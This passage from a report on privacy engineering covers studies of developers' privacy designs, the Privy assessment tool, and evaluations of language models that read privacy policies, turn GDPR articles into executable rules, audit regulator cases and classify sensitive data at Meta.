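Some of the researchers' criticism of the designs is too strict. They fault 16 developers for not using anonymisation, but a doctor usually needs to know who the patient is. The task itself also partly created the conflict between privacy and the system's purpose, since the instructions suggested selling access to health data. The sample is another weakness, because the researchers emailed 6,000 GitHub users and got only 36 usable designs (0.6%). Volunteers may care more about privacy than other developers do, in which case the typical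 design would be worse, but the study cannot show this.

### Teams that build AI products

In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool could help people without privacy expertise write an impact assessment for an AI product. They first tried a prototype with 11 practitioners. One recalled a project in which the team had not considered privacy until the end and then spent another two weeks working with other engineers.

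Users of the finished tool, Privy, describe the product, its possible uses and misuses, and the data it needs. They then choose the most important of 12 types of privacy risk and plan how to reduce them. One version is a worksheet with fixed questions. The other relies on a language model to suggest uses and risks and to generate questions about possible solutions.

Twenty-four practitioners took part, with 12 using each version. Each assessed one of two invented products, either a program that summarises meetings or a social media feature that selects an audience from instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". They had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan a response. Thirteen privacy experts rated the results from 1 to 6, where 4 meant "slightly agree", without knowing which version each practitioner had used.

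| Statement the experts rated | With language model | Worksheet only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could cause significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The language model clearly improved the assessments, but the two groups rated their versions about equally useful and easy to use. Practitioners thought their plans would work for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average score for whether the plans would work was only 3.86 across both versions. Like the developers in Senarath and Arachchilage's study, many participants could not reliably judge their own work.

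No group worked without Privy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the structured questions helped. Participants could also copy the model's descriptions of risks, so the experts were partly rating the model's writing. A good assessment doesn't guarantee a better product, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether using Privy led to better products.

In interviews afterwards, participants described obstacles that better assessments would not remove. One expected their boss to say that privacy was not the first priority. Another said that leadership would decide whether to release a feature despite the risks. A third doubted that developers' reports would reach leadership, because a developer "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for having missed something. In such a company, the assessment could become the kind of compliance paperwork that Diaz warned about.

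Lee and colleagues hope that tools like Privy will help turn ordinary practitioners into privacy champions, employees who promote privacy within their own teams. Participants reported feeling more motivated after a single 90-minute session, in which they worked on an invented product and received a $150 gift card for taking part. This is weak evidence that they would keep raising objections when a real launch was at stake. Bing's privacy champions had a recognised role at Microsoft, which probably gave them more influence than enthusiasm alone would have.

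Qiyu Li of the University of California, San Diego, presented a related approach at the 2026 PEPR conference. According to USENIX, Li argues that many privacy decisions recur and that developers can make them by answering multiple-choice questions, which would help people who do not know where to start. But Li notes that a small change in who requests the data, or why, can make an acceptable use unacceptable, so the questions have to capture those details.

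### Where the requirement gets lost

These studies suggest explanations for some of the failures in real systems, but none of them followed a single legal requirement from a lawyer's first draft to running code.

Suppose the shop's privacy notice says it uses clicks for "improving your experience". A lawyer may like this wording because it leaves room for future products. The engineer who labels the click table has to decide whether that wording covers model training. Some engineers will ask the lawyer. Others may find such conversations as tiring as Bednar and colleagues' interviewees did, and rely on their own opinion instead. Two teams could then label the same data differently without either clearly contradicting the notice.

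The shop could avoid this by having lawyers and engineers draw up the list of permitted jobs together. Meta does something similar for legal requirements that change user settings. Marek Matejka of Meta told the PEPR conference that staff from different departments first agree on the scope and value of each setting, and engineers can then finish the code within a working day. Purpose limitation is much harder to reduce to a list of settings.

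When several teams handle derived data, it can be unclear who is responsible for checking consent. The app team collects Ana's clicks, the data team computes the share of her visits that went to running shoes, and the ranking team feeds this number into a model. Each team can sincerely believe that checking her consent is another team's job. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study said the product team is not responsible "when these external teams don't tell us", referring to outside privacy teams. Another pointed out that a third-party service inside a product may use data in ways the product's developers don't know about.

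Facebook's dating service nearly had such a gap for private messages. Facebook's deletion system, DELF, rejects data types with no route to deletion. The shop could similarly refuse to create a derived table without a named owner. The owner would also need the authority to stop a job, which many of the engineers in Bednar and colleagues' survey probably lacked.

Legal review can also end too soon. In *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020) reviewed academic proposals for building privacy into software and found that the proposals assume more control over a system's design than developers now have. Teams release software in small steps and assemble it from services, some run by other companies. In IEEE's *Moving Privacy Engineering into Practice*, Gürses contrasts this with older software, which people installed once as finished code.

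A lawyer might approve the shop's recommendation system in March. In April, a developer might add the customer's location to each event, or an outside supplier might start to collect more data. The approval would then describe the old system. The shop would not catch this change with Hoepman's strategies or Privy alone if it used them only at the start of the project.

Sesame cancels a reviewer's signature whenever the reviewed code changes. The same rule would overwhelm the lawyers if it applied to legal review, because most code changes don't affect personal data. The shop could instead require a new review only when a change adds a type of data, a recipient or a purpose. It would need software to detect these changes, because developers may not realise which ones matter legally.

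## Language models as translators and checkers of privacy rules

A language model can read both a privacy notice and program code, so it is an obvious candidate for spotting the code changes that matter legally. But people use "checking compliance" for at least four tasks, and a model that does one of them well may do another badly. In the invented shop they would look like this:

- *Reading.* The model lists the data and purposes mentioned in the shop's privacy notice.
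- *Writing rules.* It turns Article 17 of the GDPR into conditions that a program can evaluate.
- *Classifying data.* It decides whether a column called `share_30d` holds personal data.
- *Judging.* It gets an account of what the shop did with Ana's clicks in April and decides whether the shop broke the law.

### Reading policies

Researchers used to build a separate program for each question about privacy policies, usually from hand-written patterns or a small model trained on labelled sentences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, July 2026) compared six of these tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on the policies of ten popular apps. Each model tried every task with two prompts, one that only described the task and a longer one that included definitions.

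Precision is the share of a program's findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have found that it did find. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Task | Measure | Older tool | Best result from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find contradictions within a policy | Precision | PolicyLint, 0% | GPT-5.2, 26.3% |
| Check for the disclosures in GDPR Article 13 | F1 | AutoCompliance, 48% | GPT-5.2, 94% |
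| Check for the disclosures in Articles 13 and 14 | F1 | PolicyChecker, 68.7% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 89.9% |
| Find terms that don't fit California's definitions | Precision | Poligraph, 66.7% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 75% |
| Summarise practices across policies | F1 | Poligraph, 67.1% | GPT-5.2, 88.2% |
| Split sentences into who does what with which data | Precision | Purpliance, 79.8% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 96.2% |
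| The same, in another tool's format | Precision | PolicyPulse, 55.4% | GPT-5.2, 88.1% |

The last column slightly overstates the models' performance because it shows the best of four combinations of model and prompt, picked after scoring. With the bare prompt, GPT-5.2 did worse than PolicyChecker. But most of the gaps are too wide for this selection to explain.

Finding contradictions was the hardest task. PolicyLint reported five, all in the policy of the retailer Shein and all wrong. Together, the models found 18 real ones. For example, Gemini found that TikTok's policy promises not to share personal information for one kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere allows sharing with business partners for advertising. Even the best combination was wrong about three times out of four, and only one combination found each of 15 of the 18, so a lawyer who ran one model once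 would have missed most of them.

Aryal and colleagues also had the models label ten older policies that legal experts had already labelled. Gemini's best F1 was 84.5% for statements about sharing data with third parties and 72.7% for those about the company's own collection. The experts' agreement with each other was 76% on both, so Aryal and colleagues liken Gemini to an extra human annotator. That may well be right, but the two numbers are not on the same scale, because the experts' figure is Cohen's kappa, which, unlike F1, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

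*Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of the same question. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn 10,000 website policies into structured records, then had a person label a sample of the extracted statements without seeing the model's labels. Where the two disagreed, a second person chose between the answers without knowing which was the model's. The model and the first person agreed on the category of data 82% of the time, but on the purpose of sharing only 52% of the time. The second person chose the model's answers significantly more often than the first person's on four of the 17 fields, and the first person's significantly more often on none.

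The sample contained only statements that GPT-5.1 had extracted, so the test doesn't measure how many the model missed. For 699 websites, OpenAI's content filter blocked the output on at least one topic.

Tang and colleagues also found that 56.5% of the practices tied to particular data were too vague for the model to identify which data they covered. A better model would not help much, because the information is missing from the policies. A policy can also contain every disclosure the GDPR requires even if the company never erases any data.

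### Writing executable rules

If a language model misreads a policy and states its reading in a sentence, a lawyer can compare that sentence with the original. The mistake is harder to notice when the model writes an executable rule, because a wrong rule still runs and returns answers as a correct one would.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models formalise ten provisions of EU law, including Articles 6, 9, 17 and 22 of the GDPR. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Large 3, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Each produced a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver searched for every combination of answers that led two trees to different results.

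Here is an invented pair for one ground of erasure in Article 17:

```
Tree A:  erase  IF  consent is withdrawn  AND  no other legal basis exists
Tree B:  erase  IF  consent is withdrawn  OR   no other legal basis exists
```

The trees contain the same conditions and look almost identical, but the solver would return two cases. In April, Ana's consent to recommendations was still in force and was the only basis for using her clicks for them, so tree B would erase clicks she had agreed to let the shop use. In June, after she had withdrawn her consent, tree B would also erase the order lines that the shop needs for the contract and the tax office.

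In about half of the 304 pairs of trees that Vernie and Grabmair could meaningfully compare, the two trees disagreed on at least one case. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 32%. These rates don't rank the models by quality, since a model that disagrees with the others may be right.

Some of the disagreements reflected real legal disputes. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and published commentary is divided on the same question. Other disagreements were mistakes, as when Kimi K2.5 required two conditions in a rule on unfair contract terms where either one is enough. The method cannot find errors that both trees share, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed one such error, shared by Kimi and GLM-5.1, in the same provision. They gave the models only the text of each article,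 without definitions, guidelines or case law, so a system given these materials might do better.

Adding more models as reviewers doesn't remove the problem. In the system described in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent drafts a scenario, a rule and a list of facts, and four others score the result. People picked 120 clear samples from the 400 that passed and examined them closely, and a legal expert reviewed their findings. Because they picked only clear samples, the study shows what kinds of error get through but not how often.

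The agents did well where the law lists explicit conditions. The right to take one's data to another service, for instance, depends on a request, on the data being the person's own, on consent or a contract, and on automated processing. They did worse on exceptions, on duties that a company breaks by doing nothing, and on who is allowed to do what:

- An outside health service examined a manufacturer's workers, which the GDPR allows under an exception for occupational medicine. The agents applied the exception to the whole programme, so the rule also let the employer's HR department use the workers' anxiety scores and medication records.
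- A customer of an online pharmacy left the box for marketing emails empty. The agents still recorded as facts that the emails were necessary for the pharmacy's legitimate interests and that the customer's rights did not override those interests.
- Another rule made identity verification a condition of having the right to one's data at all. A company may check who is asking, but the right exists before the check.

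In the pharmacy case, the agents filled in the balancing test themselves. *The Privacy Quagmire* (Zhao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to translate TikTok's and Meta's privacy policies into logic, but marks vague conditions for a person to interpret. The resulting formulas were too complex for current solvers, so a company that keeps the ambiguity may be unable to check its policy automatically, which was the reason for formalising it.

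It is also hard to know whether a rule is right. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, notes that researchers usually grade legal programs against answers from someone who read the same law, so a program can score well by making the same mistake as that reader. Bae instead graded programs against 10,901 yearly records in which Korean companies had disclosed whether they counted as small or medium-sized. Privacy law has no comparable register of correct answers, and the closest substitute is a regulator's past decisions.

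### Judging cases with Code-as-Auditor

In *Code-as-Auditor* (September 2026), Kim, Kwack and colleagues tested their system on 406 such decisions, published by South Korea's data protection commission, and on existing collections of cases on the GDPR and the AI Act. The system works in five steps.

1. GPT-5 rewrites each article of the law as code with three parts: when the article applies, what counts as complying, and what effect it has on other articles, such as creating an exception.
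2. A verifier scores the code from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including logic and syntax, and the generator revises it, for up to ten rounds.
3. The code comes with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For each case, the system splits every question into who, what, when and where, following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen.
4. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the questions from the case description with "true", "false" or "no evidence".
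5. An ordinary program runs the code on these answers and lists the articles that the organisation violated.

The "when" question matters in their main example. A Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 outside companies in June 2020. Under Article 26(2) of the Korean act, a controller that outsources processing has to disclose this so that people can check it at any time. In simplified form, the code is:

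```
Article 26(2)
  applies   IF  the controller outsources the processing of personal data
  complies  IF  it has disclosed who the contractors are
            AND people can check this at any time
```

The agency published the details on its website on 20 October 2021. A language model that only read the case classified the agency as compliant because the details were public. Code-as-Auditor also checked whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020. It had not, so people could not check the details for about 16 months, and the system reported a violation.

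Other translations have mishandled time. DAPRECO's human-written formula for the duty to prove consent tied that duty to the wrong moment. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a model from January 2024 that left time out unless the user explicitly asked for it.

Kim and colleagues counted a finding as correct if the system named an article that the organisation had violated. Every method in this table used Qwen2.5-7B to assess the cases.

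| Law | Asking the model directly, F1 | Best rival method, F1 | Code-as-Auditor, F1 | Code-as-Auditor, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.5 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| Korean act | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 | 80.0 |

Precision, calculated from the other two numbers, is about 42% on the Korean cases. Code-as-Auditor found four in five violations there, but more than half of the violations it reported were false. On the GDPR cases, about half were false. The tool could be useful for choosing which cases a lawyer should look at first, but it is far too unreliable for deciding them. Asking the small model directly found more of the Korean violations, 87.5%, but only because it reported so many violations that roughly four in five reports were false.

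It is less clear how much the method adds to a strong model. Kim and colleagues tested the method on two other areas of American law. On telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.6% to 92.0%, but GPT-5 reached 90.7% without it. On tax law, Code-as-Auditor scored 82.7% and GPT-5 Mini 81.3%. These differences of about one point are no larger than the variation between runs. The method does give reviewers code to inspect, which an answer from GPT-5 alone does not.

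Performance levelled off at around ten rounds of self-checking, and at 14 rounds the F1 score on the Korean cases fell by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the verification loop confirms only that the code is well formed, not that it preserves the law's meaning. GPT-5 also wrote the case descriptions from finished decisions, and may have removed the irrelevant and buried facts that make real files difficult.

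The system's handling of missing evidence would need to change for some GDPR rules. If the file doesn't show whether a condition is met, the system tends not to find a violation, as a court might when the accuser has to prove the case. But the controller, here the shop, has to prove consent, so a missing record of Ana's agreement counts against it.

### What a column contains

Even a correct rule depends on correct labels, and so do controls such as Meta's Policy Zones.

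Common commercial tools detect sensitive data by matching patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested two of these tools and several small models on 2,061 columns from 66 real tables. The models first identified the type of data in a column, then used the whole table to decide whether the column was sensitive. The table matters because an address is usually harmless in a list of company offices but not in a list of patients.

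| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Microsoft Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B for the type, GPT-4o-mini for the context | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Qwen3 14B's precision rose from 0.57 to 0.73 when it was given the whole table, while its recall fell by only three points. In one of the remaining errors, most of the models recognised columns of general identifiers but classified them as harmless. This error would hurt the shop badly, because Ana's customer number is such an identifier.

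Speed is a problem too. Qwen3 14B took 1.62 seconds per column, so a million columns would take one machine almost 19 days. Meta has described having more than 100 million schemas across over 100 data systems, where each schema lists the fields of a table, log or other data store.

### Meta's classifier

In June 2026, Meta published an account of how it classifies data on this scale. Its main example is a field called `age`, which in a user profile is a person's age and needs protection, but in a caching system is the number of seconds a program may keep a temporary copy. If the classifier confuses the two, it either restricts a harmless pipeline or leaves personal data unprotected. Meta's engineers found that showing the model the code that defined the field fixed the mistake reliably, while rewording the prompt did not.

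The classifier therefore starts by collecting evidence from code, data lineage, ownership records and earlier scans, and condenses it into what Meta calls an evidence brief. For a field called `user_payload.email_address`, the brief might contain:

| Signal | Points towards personal data? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The contents look like email addresses | Yes | 0.9 |
| Lineage connects the field to a log of user activity | Yes | 0.8 |
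| An infrastructure team owns it | No | 0.3 |
| The privacy label it already has | Hidden from the model | |

Meta hides the existing label from the model because the model could otherwise copy it, which would make an old mistake look newly confirmed. Rules that the system learns automatically may not use hidden fields either.

Fixed rules then decide about 85% of requests, in a few milliseconds each. The remaining 15% or so are new or ambiguous, and a language model decides those from the brief. This takes seconds and roughly 400 times as much computing per request. By that ratio, the model accounts for almost 99% of the computing used to decide requests, which helps explain why Meta wants rules to take over as much as possible. According to a description of a talk on the same system, published by the conference series @Scale, the aim is to drive use of the model "toward near-zero".

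Meta checks a sample of the classifier's decisions with a different, larger model, so that the classifier doesn't evaluate its own work. The larger model judges each decision under three prompts, and Meta takes the majority verdict. One prompt asks it to classify the field directly, another asks it to criticise the evidence first, and the third gives it only metadata such as ownership and lineage, without names. Still, three verdicts from one model are likely to share its blind spots, as Kimi and GLM-5.1 shared theirs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experts. Meta also measures everything against a set of labels that people have reviewed. One change seemed to improve the classifier when engineers scored it against the model's own earlier labels, but scoring against the reviewed labels showed that the classifier had drifted from the policy.

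When the system detects a stable pattern, it proposes a new fixed rule. The rule has to pass a test on reviewed labels that were not used to create it, then run on live traffic without affecting anything. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. One broad rule let the system decide more cases automatically but missed more fields of a sensitive type. Engineers found this in the trial run and narrowed the rule before it took effect.

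People also review individual decisions if the model's confidence is low, the judges disagree, the data may belong to a rare sensitive category, or removing one weak signal would change the answer.

The post doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, precision or recall, or how often the judges agree with the human labels. The 85% figure is only the share of requests that the rules answer. The design is sensible and the post is unusually frank about mistakes, but an outsider cannot tell from it how much sensitive data goes unlabelled.

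### A million fields

Meta warns that accuracy alone can mislead, and mentions a classifier that scored well even though it labelled almost everything non-sensitive. If one in 100 of a company's fields is sensitive, a program that labels every field non-sensitive is 99% accurate but misses every sensitive field.

Now take a classifier that recognises 95% of sensitive fields (its recall) and 95% of harmless ones (its specificity).

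| | 10,000 sensitive fields | 990,000 harmless fields |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Labelled harmless | 500 | 940,500 |

Its accuracy is 95%, four points below that of the useless program. It misses 500 sensitive fields and raises 49,500 false alarms, so only 16% of the fields it flags are sensitive.

People could clear the false alarms by reviewing all 59,000 flagged fields. At one minute each, this would take about 980 hours, or more than half a year of one person's work. But it would not find any of the 500 missed fields, which are among the 941,000 that the classifier did not flag. A reviewer who checked those at random would find about one missed field in every 1,900. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to 990, but the classifier would still miss the same 500 fields.

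Random samples are a poor way to test for rare data. Meta deliberately picks examples of rare sensitive categories for people to label, along with harmless fields that look sensitive and fields whose signals conflict. This tests only the rare categories Meta has thought of.

### From a requirement to a control

*From Legalese to Logic* (Kirti and Shivalingaiah, 2026) describes another Meta system, which uses a model throughout the process of turning a legal requirement into running code. The model helps engineers break the requirement into tasks, follow the lineage graph to the affected data, choose where to enforce or monitor the rule, and track the work until someone has verified it.

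They name two kinds of failure, misinterpretations and gaps in lineage. In the shop, the language model might read Ana's refusal of "training" as covering only the ranking model, and leave out a second model that predicts which customers will stop buying. The shop would then train the second model on her clicks even if every later step worked correctly. Or the language model might interpret the refusal correctly but follow a lineage graph that lacks an analyst's exported copy. A final check using the same graph would miss the copy too, so the shop would need other evidence, such as storage logs or planted customer records.

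### Should a model propose or decide?

Nguyen and colleagues think language models should not turn law into rules with full autonomy, because the errors they found were consistent, executable and legally wrong. The tests in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* led to the same conclusion, that the model should generate candidates and people should verify them. The model tested there is old, and current ones translate better. But the worst errors ran without error messages and looked plausible, and a stronger model's remaining errors could well do the same.

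Meta considers manual labelling infeasible for the amount of data it holds, and lets software assign some labels automatically when the software's confidence is high enough. Cohn-Gordon (2026), in *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, also argues for automation. Many privacy reviews, Cohn-Gordon argues, end up requiring every team to fill in a questionnaire and send screenshots to a reviewer, which no sensible company would do to check its software tests. Cohn-Gordon proposes defining the requirements in advance and letting software check them.

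Counting rules and data separately resolves much of this disagreement. People can read Meta's roughly 500 privacy requirements, but nobody can read the labels on 100 million schemas. Cohn-Gordon's argument also supports automatic checks of requirements that people have already defined, which is compatible with people approving every rule.

The dispute over human review does apply to labels. People at Meta approve the rules that could weaken protection, but the model handles 15% of requests, and many of its answers take effect without anyone checking them. At this volume the alternative is usually no label, so automated judgement is defensible if the company measures what the model misses. Letting a model write a rule and put it into force unreviewed is much harder to justify, because one bad rule can mislabel thousands of fields at once and reviewing it takes little effort by comparison.

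Human reviewers can also miss errors. Legal experts approved DAPRECO's faulty consent formula, and people in the Wolfram tests accepted several wrong translations and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that relies mainly on test cases instead. Experts write typical and unusual cases with the right answers, and a rule must pass all of them before it goes live. Bae's warning applies here too, since an expert who misreads the law will write the misreading into the tests.

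Cases are still easier to judge than formulas, so Vernie and Grabmair turn the solver's output into short stories about invented people and companies. A tired lawyer might overlook the misplaced OR in tree B but would probably object to a story in which a customer switches off recommendations and the shop deletes her tax records.
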